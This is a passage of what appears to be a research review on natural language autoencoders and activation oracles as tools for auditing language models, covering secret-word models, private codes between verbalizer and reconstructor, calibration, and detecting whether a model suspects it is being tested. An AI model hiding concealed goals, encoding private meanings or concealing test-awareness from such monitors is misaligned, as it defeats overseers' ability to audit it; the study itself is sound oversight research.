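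Karvonen and colleagues got a clearer result with models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. None of the prompts referred to the word, so an oracle could not find it by recovering the prompt. The oracle still named it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. A general habit of naming common words can't explain this either, unless those words happen to be the secrets.

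*Latent-knowledge tests* look for information that a model has inferred from a text but doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested for three kinds: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They asked Qwen3-8B for each one in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or only NLA descriptions of four to eight activations recorded as it read the document. With almost every wording, it did better with the descriptions.

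Li and colleagues found that using the text worked as well as using the verbalizer, but here the same model did worse with the text. Although this counts against their finding, it doesn't mean the activations held information missing from the document. Given only the document, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B, so the clues were in the text. Qwen3-8B apparently picked them up while reading but failed to use them when answering.

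The NLA's training could also explain the result. Its verbalizer was first trained on examples written from text and then had long practice in describing documents. It may have recovered some of the wording and inferred the period itself, and Qwen3-8B could then copy that answer. A stricter comparison would give Qwen3-8B the same practice in describing documents from their text, then test whether it still did better with the NLA descriptions.

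Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a limit that helps to reconcile these findings. If the text a model read settles a question, then:

information in the description ≤ information in the activation ≤ information in the text

The limit is on what an ideal reader could extract. A weak reader can do better with a description, just as a student can do better with a summary than with the book. The limit also applies only to questions that the text settles. It doesn't cover facts from the target's training or how the target reached an answer, which are what an auditor most wants from a verbalizer.

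Denamganaï tested one question of the latter kind on two open models: whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier could detect this from the activation, so the information was there. But the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a reader could learn little from them about its role. An activation oracle also did worse than the classifier.

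### Oracles that stop reporting a familiar word

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that more training on a target can make an oracle worse at reading it. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each conceal one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations and compared it with an oracle trained on the original model.

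It was the worst. The table shows results for copies that trained only on the word game and gave helpful hints.

| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

These scores are far above Karvonen and colleagues' 21 per cent, partly because the activations came from the copies' own replies, which included hints. Hints don't explain the whole gap, since the original oracle also did well when the replies were uninformative. All the oracles did worse, and differed less from each other, on copies that refused to give hints.

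Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the word inside the oracle that failed to name it, and they traced the failure to the oracle's middle and later layers. A plausible explanation is that every activation in the oracle's training carried a trace of "leaf", whatever the question and correct answer. A feature that is always present doesn't help predict the answer, so the oracle would have learned to leave it out.

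The resulting error is an omission, so counting false claims would miss it. If an auditor trains an oracle on the suspect model, the oracle may fail to detect what sets that model apart. Training on the original model avoids this problem, and comparing answers from several oracles with different training would help expose what one of them misses.

### When the signal contains an expectation

Unlike a photograph, an activation can contain an expectation, such as the planned "rabbit". When a language model has just processed "a plate with a knife and a", its activation probably encodes "fork". A verbalizer's description that mentions a fork would then be true of the activation, even though the text contains no fork.

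The verbalizer could also have produced that claim without reading the expectation. Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles both start as copies of the target, so they share its priors. If the verbalizer recovers only the word "knife" and guesses the rest, it will guess "fork", which is also what the target expects. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the verbalizer read anything beyond the text. Activation oracles are also trained to predict the words that follow an activation, which they can often do by recovering the text and continuing it themselves.

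The same ambiguity affects the shuffled profiles. Li and colleagues attribute "Pakistan" to the verbalizer's own knowledge. But the target also started as a Llama 3, and training it on a profile containing "France" may not have erased its earlier association with the name. Its activation could contain both countries, in which case the verbalizer decoded the older association correctly and missed the newer one. Marking the answers against the two sets of profiles can't separate these explanations.

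A verbalizer from another model family would have somewhat different priors, but so far such verbalizers have performed poorly. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, it averaged about 0.08 on the questions about topics such as currencies and athletes, compared with 0.64 for Llama 3 reading its own activations. Given the activations from the text about paella and the Balearic Islands, Ministral answered that the dish came from Japan.

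The alternative is to change the target and leave the verbalizer alone. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs on which the target and the verbalizer give different answers, then checking whether the verbalizer's answer moves towards the target's. Training creates such differences in the models with secret words. Researchers can also add a concept directly to the target's activations while it reads an unrelated text, which is the closest equivalent to showing an image model a fifth leg. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's prior makes the concept likely, so a description that names it must have drawn on the activations.

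Bazzani and Mossing ran this test with 58 concepts. They also tried to reduce false claims by rewarding an NLA for statements that a judge could confirm from the text and penalising it for statements the judge could refute. The descriptions became more accurate about the text, but the NLA became less likely to report an added concept. One likely reason is that the judge sees only the text, so a true report of something that exists only in the activation looks made up.

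## Rebuilding the signal from its description

A second model can test a description by trying to reconstruct the signal from the text alone. If the text were unrelated to the signal, the second model could do no better than returning the average signal every time. If it does better than that on signals outside its training data, the text must contain information about the signal it describes.

The result applies to the description as a whole. Suppose a captioner writes "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa" for a photograph of a brown cat asleep on a red sofa. Someone who paints a picture from the caption will get the colours, the sofa and the pose right. The painting will be much closer to the photograph than an average picture would be, even though the caption's main claim is false.

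### Predicting a brain recording from text

Search decoders for brain recordings have this test built in, because they score each candidate text by how well it predicts the recording. *Brain-to-text* (2015) describes an early example, which decodes speech from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Ma, Cui and colleagues use the same approach to decode Chinese from fMRI in *Non-invasive Continuous Chinese Language Semantic Decoding and Reconstruction*. Both decoders use a language prior to choose between texts that fit the recording about equally well.

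Horikawa's decoder revises a description until it matches the brain activity. To check whether a language model had supplied the sentence structure, Horikawa compared how well the descriptions matched the brain activity before and after their words were shuffled. The original order matched better than every version with all the words shuffled, and it ranked in the top 0.001 per cent of versions with only the nouns shuffled. If the brain activity had determined only which words to include, the shuffled versions should have matched about as well as the original.

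A scrambled sentence might match badly just because it is not normal English. In a second check that avoids this problem, Horikawa trained the brain decoders on captions with scrambled word order but left the language model that proposes words unchanged. The output still contained words that suited the video, but it was incoherent, so the language model did not impose sentence structure by itself.

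Decoders like these learn the link between text and brain activity from texts that people wrote or heard, so "forest" keeps its ordinary meaning. The reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead learns mainly from the verbalizer's descriptions. If the verbalizer tends to write "market" for one kind of activation, the reconstructor can learn that connection whether or not the input text mentioned a market.

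### Deleting one claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could help check individual claims. They deleted one claim at a time from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, it rose more when they removed a true claim than a false one. But removing a false claim also raised the error more if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is "only a weak per-claim verifier".

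Related false claims probably help because they hint at the topic. For example, the invented title "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" still points the reconstructor towards Korean court history, and deleting it removes that hint along with the error.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld interpret the result as evidence that the score rewards a claim for being close to what the activation encodes, not for being true. True claims about a text are usually the closest, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones, which would produce the order that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. The score is therefore still weak evidence that a claim about the text is true.

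The main concern is with claims about what an activation does. For example, a description might say that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the activation. Replacing the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector. The deletion test does not address this, because all the deleted claims were about the input text.

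Changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour is a more direct test of such a claim. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers earned a penalty and applied the change to the activation, as they had with the rabbit and the mouse. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

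### Changing one claim

Deleting a claim removes both a detail and a hint about the topic. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) separated the two by replacing the detail with a false alternative, like changing one king's name to another's. The topic stays the same, so a worse reconstruction suggests that the reconstructor was using the name itself.

Dingeto measured reconstruction with this score:

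r = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Here c is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt activation and the real one, after centring, and c₀ is the average similarity to activations from other texts. An r of 0 is chance level, and an r of 1 means the rebuilt and real activations point in the same direction. The reconstruction counts as depending on a claim if changing the claim lowers r by more than a chosen threshold.

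The NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on ordinary web text. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1 per cent lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. The share was 4.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 per cent at a threshold of 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds, because the test misses some details that the activation encodes. When a related check used a topic known to be in the activation, the reconstruction score detected it only 28 per cent of the time. If the test that changes a claim is about as sensitive, the true share would be nearer 7 per cent.

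The 2 per cent figure is low partly because few of the claims were right to begin with. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 per cent of this NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted, and swapping one wrong name for another shouldn't make a reconstruction worse. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the reconstructor ignores 98 per cent of the true claims. Even so, a reader can tell little from a score of 0.84 about whether any particular name or quotation is correct.

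The results of this test depend heavily on the quality of the edits. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68.4 per cent of cases. Most of its faulty edits also rewrote surrounding words, which made the share of claims that seemed to matter about seven times too high. The final results use another model, whose edits were valid 99.3 per cent of the time.

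Dingeto also altered whole descriptions to find out what the score depends on.

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.75 |
| Mask words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The score depends mostly on the description's general meaning. The reconstructor scored only 0.27 when given the text that the target model had been reading, partly because it was trained on descriptions rather than ordinary web text. Even so, a description made up mostly of unsupported claims scored three times as high.

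The activation may lack many of the details, in which case the verbalizer would have to guess them. Simple classifiers that read a single activation had a chance-corrected accuracy of about 6 per cent for specific facts and about 18 per cent for the general meaning.

### Words that only the partner understands

A reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. To study this, Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from a template, with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activations came from a point after the object but before the activity, so they could not contain the activity or the ending. Dingeto then trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor together on these activations in the standard way.

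One description scored 0.94. The table shows its five claims and how much the score fell when Dingeto changed each one.

| Part of the story | True value | Description | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity (not yet mentioned) | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending (not yet mentioned) | bead | shell | 0.00 |

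The reconstruction hardly used the one correct claim and depended on three false ones. The word "paint" mattered most, although the activation could not contain information about the activity. The two models had apparently learned to use these words as signals for other properties of the activation. Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found it in all five runs with standard training.

A reconstructor that has never trained on the pair's descriptions can expose this. When Dingeto used one, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23 in the parts of the story with private wording. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse at using descriptions.

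Paraphrasing is a weaker check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased NLA descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence that the NLAs did not encode much information in their exact wording. But if a description uses "market" as a private signal, the French translation still refers to a market and can carry the same private meaning.

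Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out private meanings. For example, if a program swaps "forest" and "market" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation, every reconstruction is as good as before. But a person reading the descriptions would now think of the wrong place.

Denamganaï then looked for private conventions in two released NLAs. In the test, a program received an NLA's description of an activation from a conversation and had to pick the true account of that conversation from a set in which every other account had one or two claims altered. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another NLA family did no worse than the verbalizer's own reconstructor. For Gemma-3-12B, the verbalizer's own reconstructor did better when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that this pair had some private conventions.

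The descriptions for both models gave little help in picking the true account, so those conventions were not the main problem. A language model judging from the descriptions closed about 12 per cent of the gap between an uninformed score and a perfect one for Qwen, and 25 per cent for Gemma. The same judge closed 92 to 100 per cent of the gap when it read the conversation. Both NLAs reconstruct activations well, but their descriptions leave out or misstate most of the details that separate a true account from a close rival.

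### Does training add false claims?

If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training should gradually remove the false ones. But in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' runs on three Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. They take this as a sign that the reward does not directly encourage invention.

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that false claims increased. They combined two measures, each relative to its value after the warm start:

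index = ½ × (R / R₀ + D / D₀)

R is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, and D is the number of writing defects per description, such as unfinished sentences or conflicting statements. During training, the index rose with the FVE; their correlation was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B and 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B.

The correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes false claims, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Writing defects can also account for much of the index's increase. If the share of faulty claims rose from 70 to 77 per cent and the number of defects from 0.7 to 1.4, the index would rise from 1 to ½ × (1.1 + 2), or 1.55, almost entirely because of the writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw writing quality decline steadily, so this index might have risen in their runs too.

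The two studies still disagree, because Lek and colleagues found that faulty claims increased when counted separately. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner found the same trend with a measure that excludes writing quality. They trained a natural language autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge its claims about the text. The share of plausible claims fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end of training.

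One possible explanation is that the Claude target models are probably much more capable than the open ones, and their verbalizers start as copies of them. Zhang and Turner point out that the NLA for Opus 4.6 was right far more often than theirs, in 64 per cent of its claims about themes and 24 per cent of those about details, even though its FVE was lower (0.61, compared with 0.70).

Description length may also matter. The Claude NLAs write up to about 500 tokens per activation, while both studies of open models limited descriptions to 150. A shorter description has to fit the information needed for reconstruction into fewer words, which could favour dense strings of suggestive words over accurate sentences. The studies also used different judges, which may have applied different standards for when a loose paraphrase counts as a false claim.

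Some of the increase may come from descriptions becoming more specific, which is how Bauer and colleagues explained a similar rise with their activation oracles. In Lek and colleagues' runs, descriptions distinguished similar texts better as training went on. No study has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

The reward applies to the whole description. A description with the correct topic and an invented quotation can get a higher reward than a vague description with no errors, and training then makes both the topic and the quotation more likely.

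### Starting from false statements

Zhang and Turner also changed the summaries that an NLA learns to imitate in its warm start, to find out which faults the later training would correct. In one version, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The NLA stopped writing this sentence within the first 100 of 780 training steps. A sentence that is identical for every activation can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it uses some of the 150 tokens. In another version, the summaries praised Carthage throughout. The praise disappeared almost as quickly, and only 0.6 per cent of descriptions mentioned the city after 200 steps.

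False statements that varied with the text were much harder to remove. In another version, Zhang and Turner told Claude to write only false statements related to each text. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares the resulting NLA with a normal one.

| Summaries in the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
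|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The final FVE scores are almost equal, but the normal NLA made about eleven times as many plausible claims. An auditor who compared only FVE would have no reason to prefer the normal NLA.

In the false summaries, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented the rest. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. A correct last word may therefore account for much of the score. The reconstructor may also have learned a pattern in the false statements, for example if texts about crafts tended to prompt inventions about villages. The experiment used one fairly small model and 20,000 documents, so the effect may differ in larger NLAs.

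### A true description that earns nothing

The reconstruction reward can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that has only two numbers and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

Suppose the activation points right and the description correctly calls it horizontal, which cuts four possibilities to two. The reconstructor has to return a single vector of length 1. If it returns "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess does better in either case, so the description brings no reward on average.

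For activations of length 1, the lowest possible average error given a description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Right and left cancel out, as do all four directions together, so μ is zero with or without the word "horizontal".

Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA to reward descriptions like this one. Its reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy of (1, 0) is (0.55, 0.5), with noise of standard deviation 0.6 in each number. Without a description, "right" has a probability of 0.51 and "up" has 0.44, so the best estimate lies between them, with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out "up" and raises the probability of "right" to 0.96. The squared error drops to about 0.01, so the description earns a reward.

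Flow-NLA repeats this over a range of noise levels. It mixes the activation x with random noise ε:

noisy activation = a·x + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor's output gives an estimate ε̂ of the noise, and the verbalizer's reward is

reward = − ½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ, where λ = log(a² / b²)

The integral runs from λ = −8, which is almost pure noise, to λ = 8, which is almost no noise. Intermediate levels matter most. With almost no noise, the reconstructor can read the activation directly, without the description. With pure noise, only the average activation matters, as in an ordinary NLA. Apart from a term that is the same for every description, the reward is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor's model assigns to the activation given the description. In the four-direction example, the reward for "horizontal" is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the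 gain from halving the number of possibilities.

Lek and colleagues trained ordinary NLAs and Flow-NLAs on the same three models. The table shows how well a judge could use the descriptions to answer classification questions and to predict whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The behaviour score is an F1 averaged over those three outcomes.

| Target model | Training | Classification | Behaviour | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
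|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced the share of faulty claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points, with little change in classification. Vaguer descriptions could also have lowered that share, but they probably don't explain most of the reduction. On the harder test with pairs of similar texts, Flow-NLA matched the ordinary NLA for Apertus and did slightly worse for Qwen and Gemma.

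Flow-NLA's improvement came mainly from preventing a rise in the share of faulty claims. Ordinary training raised that share, but under Flow-NLA it was near or below its post-warm-start level late in training. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted in all three models.

It is also unclear why the new reward helps. The four-direction example explains why an ordinary NLA may leave out true information, but not why it adds false information. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that a false phrase can still earn a reward under Flow-NLA if it helps predict the activation, and that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone. Flow-NLA also trains its reconstructor on the verbalizer's own descriptions, so the two models could still develop private wording.

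## Deciding which claims to believe

A reader who can't check most of a description can still judge which of its claims are more likely to be true. The main signs are whether the describer repeats the claim when run again, how confident it is in the claim, and whether a question suggested the claim. All three depend on the describer's probabilities, so a false claim that the language prior strongly favours can look reliable on every one.

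### Asking again

A describer that samples its words can describe the same signal several times, so readers can check whether its descriptions agree. Bauer and colleagues tried this with activation oracles on the secret-word task, in which the target model hints at a word but never says it. A single answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they drew ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases remained. In 1,000 cases, the filter would keep about 183 right answers, while single answers would give about 466. Failing the filter therefore doesn't show that a claim is false.

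The method relies on wrong guesses being spread over many answers, so it fails when one wrong answer dominates. Suppose a report generator ignores the X-ray and writes "no effusion" with a probability of 90 per cent. There is a 93 per cent chance that at least eight of ten reports will contain the phrase, whether or not the patient has fluid around the lungs.

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the medical model Lingshu-32B received a photograph of the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins, and wrongly answered "colon" in eight of ten samples. At least 80 per cent of samples agreed for 20.4 per cent of this model's wrong answers and for 8.9 per cent of the wrong answers from all five models tested.

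AUROC, the score used to compare the detection methods, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A method no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. A program that looks for contradictions between samples scored 0.43 on Lingshu-32B. *RadFlag* (2024) describes a similar method for radiology, which flags claims that few other reports on the same image support, and reports high precision. But that method averaged 0.46 on the endoscopy questions. Confidently repeated errors are too rare to fully explain these low scores, so the right answers must often have varied about as much as the wrong ones.

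Agreement among a model's repeated answers may be weaker evidence that they are correct when the model reasons before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68 per cent of confident errors by text-only models persisted across ten resamplings. This is partly because the errors were confident, since a model that gives an answer a probability of 95 per cent will usually repeat it.

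Descriptions of other signals help expose a shared default, as they did with the word "book". If "no effusion" appears in nine of ten reports on this X-ray and nine of ten reports on other patients' X-rays, the agreement is not evidence about this patient.

### Asking at the neighbouring tokens

A researcher can also use a verbalizer to describe the activations next to the one of interest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim about the final token. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They trusted recurring themes most, and themes are more reliable than details in general.

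Recurring claims helped the researchers explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model wrote in it. They hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer wasn't just prone to mentioning languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

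Neighbouring activations share most of their context, so descriptions of ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent descriptions would. A habit such as mentioning books can recur at every token. The link between recurrence and truth has been measured only for claims about the input text, and a real internal state may last for just one token.

In one test, a rigged calculator tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy there and had not planned to deceive. A rule that discarded every claim appearing at only one token would have removed this one. The method takes too much compute to be practical for every token of a transcript longer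 than about ten thousand tokens.

### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

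An oracle that is right 40 per cent of the time and always reports 40 per cent confidence has an ECE of 0, but its confidence can't help anyone choose between two answers. AUROC measures whether it can, by giving the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five scores on the secret-word task in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. The task had 20 possible words, and they used 6,000 cases for each of four oracles. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the oracles.

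| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of replying "very high" when asked for its confidence | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
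| Probability of the answer among the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The written confidence numbers were useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. The probability of the label "very high" was more informative. That label was nearly always the most likely one, but its probability still varied with whether the answer was right.

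Scoring the candidates worked best because it excluded generic answers. At least 98 per cent of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. In 32 to 48 per cent of these cases, scoring the candidates found the right word, compared with 5 per cent by chance. The oracles had therefore extracted some information about the word, but their usual answers outweighed it. Sampling more answers would not always have helped. When none of 20 sampled answers contained the word, scoring the candidates still found it in 23 to 30 per cent of cases.

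This method works only if the list of candidates contains the right answer. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so one can look convincing even if all are wrong. An auditor can test for this by scoring the same list on the activations of a model that has no such secret.

An agreement rate also doesn't directly give a probability, because it depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks words. For one oracle, the ECE of the agreement rate was 0.61 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.04 at 1.75. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature, and ten samples worked nearly as well as twenty.

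When some answers are known, a formula fitted to them can also convert a poor score into a calibrated one, but the calibration may not carry over to new cases. For one oracle, a standard formula cut the ECE of the written numbers from 0.58 to 0.009 when the same secret words occurred in fitting and testing, but the ECE was still 0.22 when the test used different words. The fitted formula mostly reflected the oracle's overall accuracy. An auditor looking for an unknown objective usually has neither known answers nor a list of candidates. For that situation, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement or the answer's probability to decide which claims to investigate first.

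### Confidence in objects and findings

A model's output probabilities are a fairly weak guide to which objects in its captions are hallucinated. *MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) tested them on four vision-language models that are now old. For LLaVA, the probability of an object's name detected hallucinated objects with an AUROC of about 0.71. A small classifier reached 0.91 by also using the model's attention to the image, the number of times the caption named the object and other features, but it had to be trained on captions with known errors. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) also reports better detection from attention to the image than from four measures based on output probabilities. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) attributes the weakness of such measures to the language model's overconfidence.

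The endoscopy results of Lawal and colleagues follow the same pattern. The best measure based on word probabilities averaged 0.66, while a classifier that used the model's internal states scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on answers from the same collection, marked by the same grading program, while the other methods had no such training.

Stated confidence is no more reliable in medicine than in oracles. *HalluCXR* reports that Qwen2-VL gave its confidence as 100 per cent in 89 per cent of its responses about chest X-rays, and that 73.6 per cent of those responses contained hallucinations.

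Training can improve this. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to give a confidence p after each sentence. The reward was proportional to log p if the radiologist's report supported the sentence and to log(1 − p) if it didn't. For a sentence with a 70 per cent chance of support, the average reward is highest at p = 0.7, so exaggerating confidence lowers it. The table shows what remained when they kept only the more confident sentences.

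| Confidence out of 10 | Sentences kept before training | Supported | Sentences kept after training | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 6,131 | 42.5% | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| 8 or more | 5,128 | 44.7% | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| 10 | 1,379 | 44.7% | 53 | 64.2% |

After training, confidence gave some indication of whether a sentence was correct, but about a third of the 53 most confident sentences were still wrong by this measure. Filtering also removed many correct findings, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest sending doubtful sentences to a radiologist instead of deleting them.

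A generator could also earn this reward without using the X-ray. If 98 per cent of patients have no collapsed lung and 70 per cent have a heart of normal size, it could always report both as normal, with confidences of 98 and 70 per cent. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated. They would also have an AUROC above 0.5, because the higher-confidence sentence, about the lung, is right more often. An evaluator should test whether confidence depends on the image by comparing scores for the same sentence between patients for whom it is true and patients for whom it is false.

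### The question as a cue

An oracle can use its question as a hint, and some wrong answers in the secret-word task repeated a word from the question, such as "secret". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to an NLA's unprompted claims than to an oracle's answers. An unprompted description still reflects the NLA's own tendencies, and it has room for only a few claims, so an omission is little evidence that something is absent.

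The wording of the question also matters. In one test, researchers asked oracles why an assistant had deliberately given a poor answer. Rewordings such as changing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" shifted scores by up to 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An elaborate answer like this can seem insightful because it fits the form of the question.

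Yes-or-no questions have the opposite problem when an oracle has a default answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often said "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattering answers, the original oracle was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, but the gap between its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. To use that gap, an auditor can ask the same question about activations from ordinary conversations and check whether "Yes" is unusually likely in the case of interest.

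### Changing what the model should believe

Researchers can test a claim about what a model believes by changing a condition that should strengthen or weaken the belief and seeing whether the descriptions change with it. No source text can confirm such a claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method on claims that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. For each transcript, they had the NLA describe 50 random tokens of the model's response, and they counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading program found this suspicion in at least one description.

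- **Tests against ordinary use.** Two of 50 transcripts (4 per cent) from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool counted as aware. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words.
- **Steering.** The researchers took the difference between the activations for a prompt that described a test and those for a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the rate on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
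- **More realistic prompts.** They rewrote 11 tests, for example turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be chance.

These results show that the descriptions respond to something connected with testing, but they don't settle whether it is a belief. The first and third comparisons change the text, so a verbalizer that recovered an exam question and inferred a test from it would produce the same pattern. Steering is stronger evidence because the prompt stays the same, but the added vector may carry the topic of testing rather than a belief that the current conversation is a test. The two aware transcripts from ordinary use were both conversations about designing evaluations, which illustrates the difference.

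The rates are also useful only for comparison. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, independently of the others, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware from false alarms alone, and at one in a hundred, 39 per cent would. The method can also miss real suspicions. On the blackmail test, Claude openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include that passage.

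### A model that marks its suspicion

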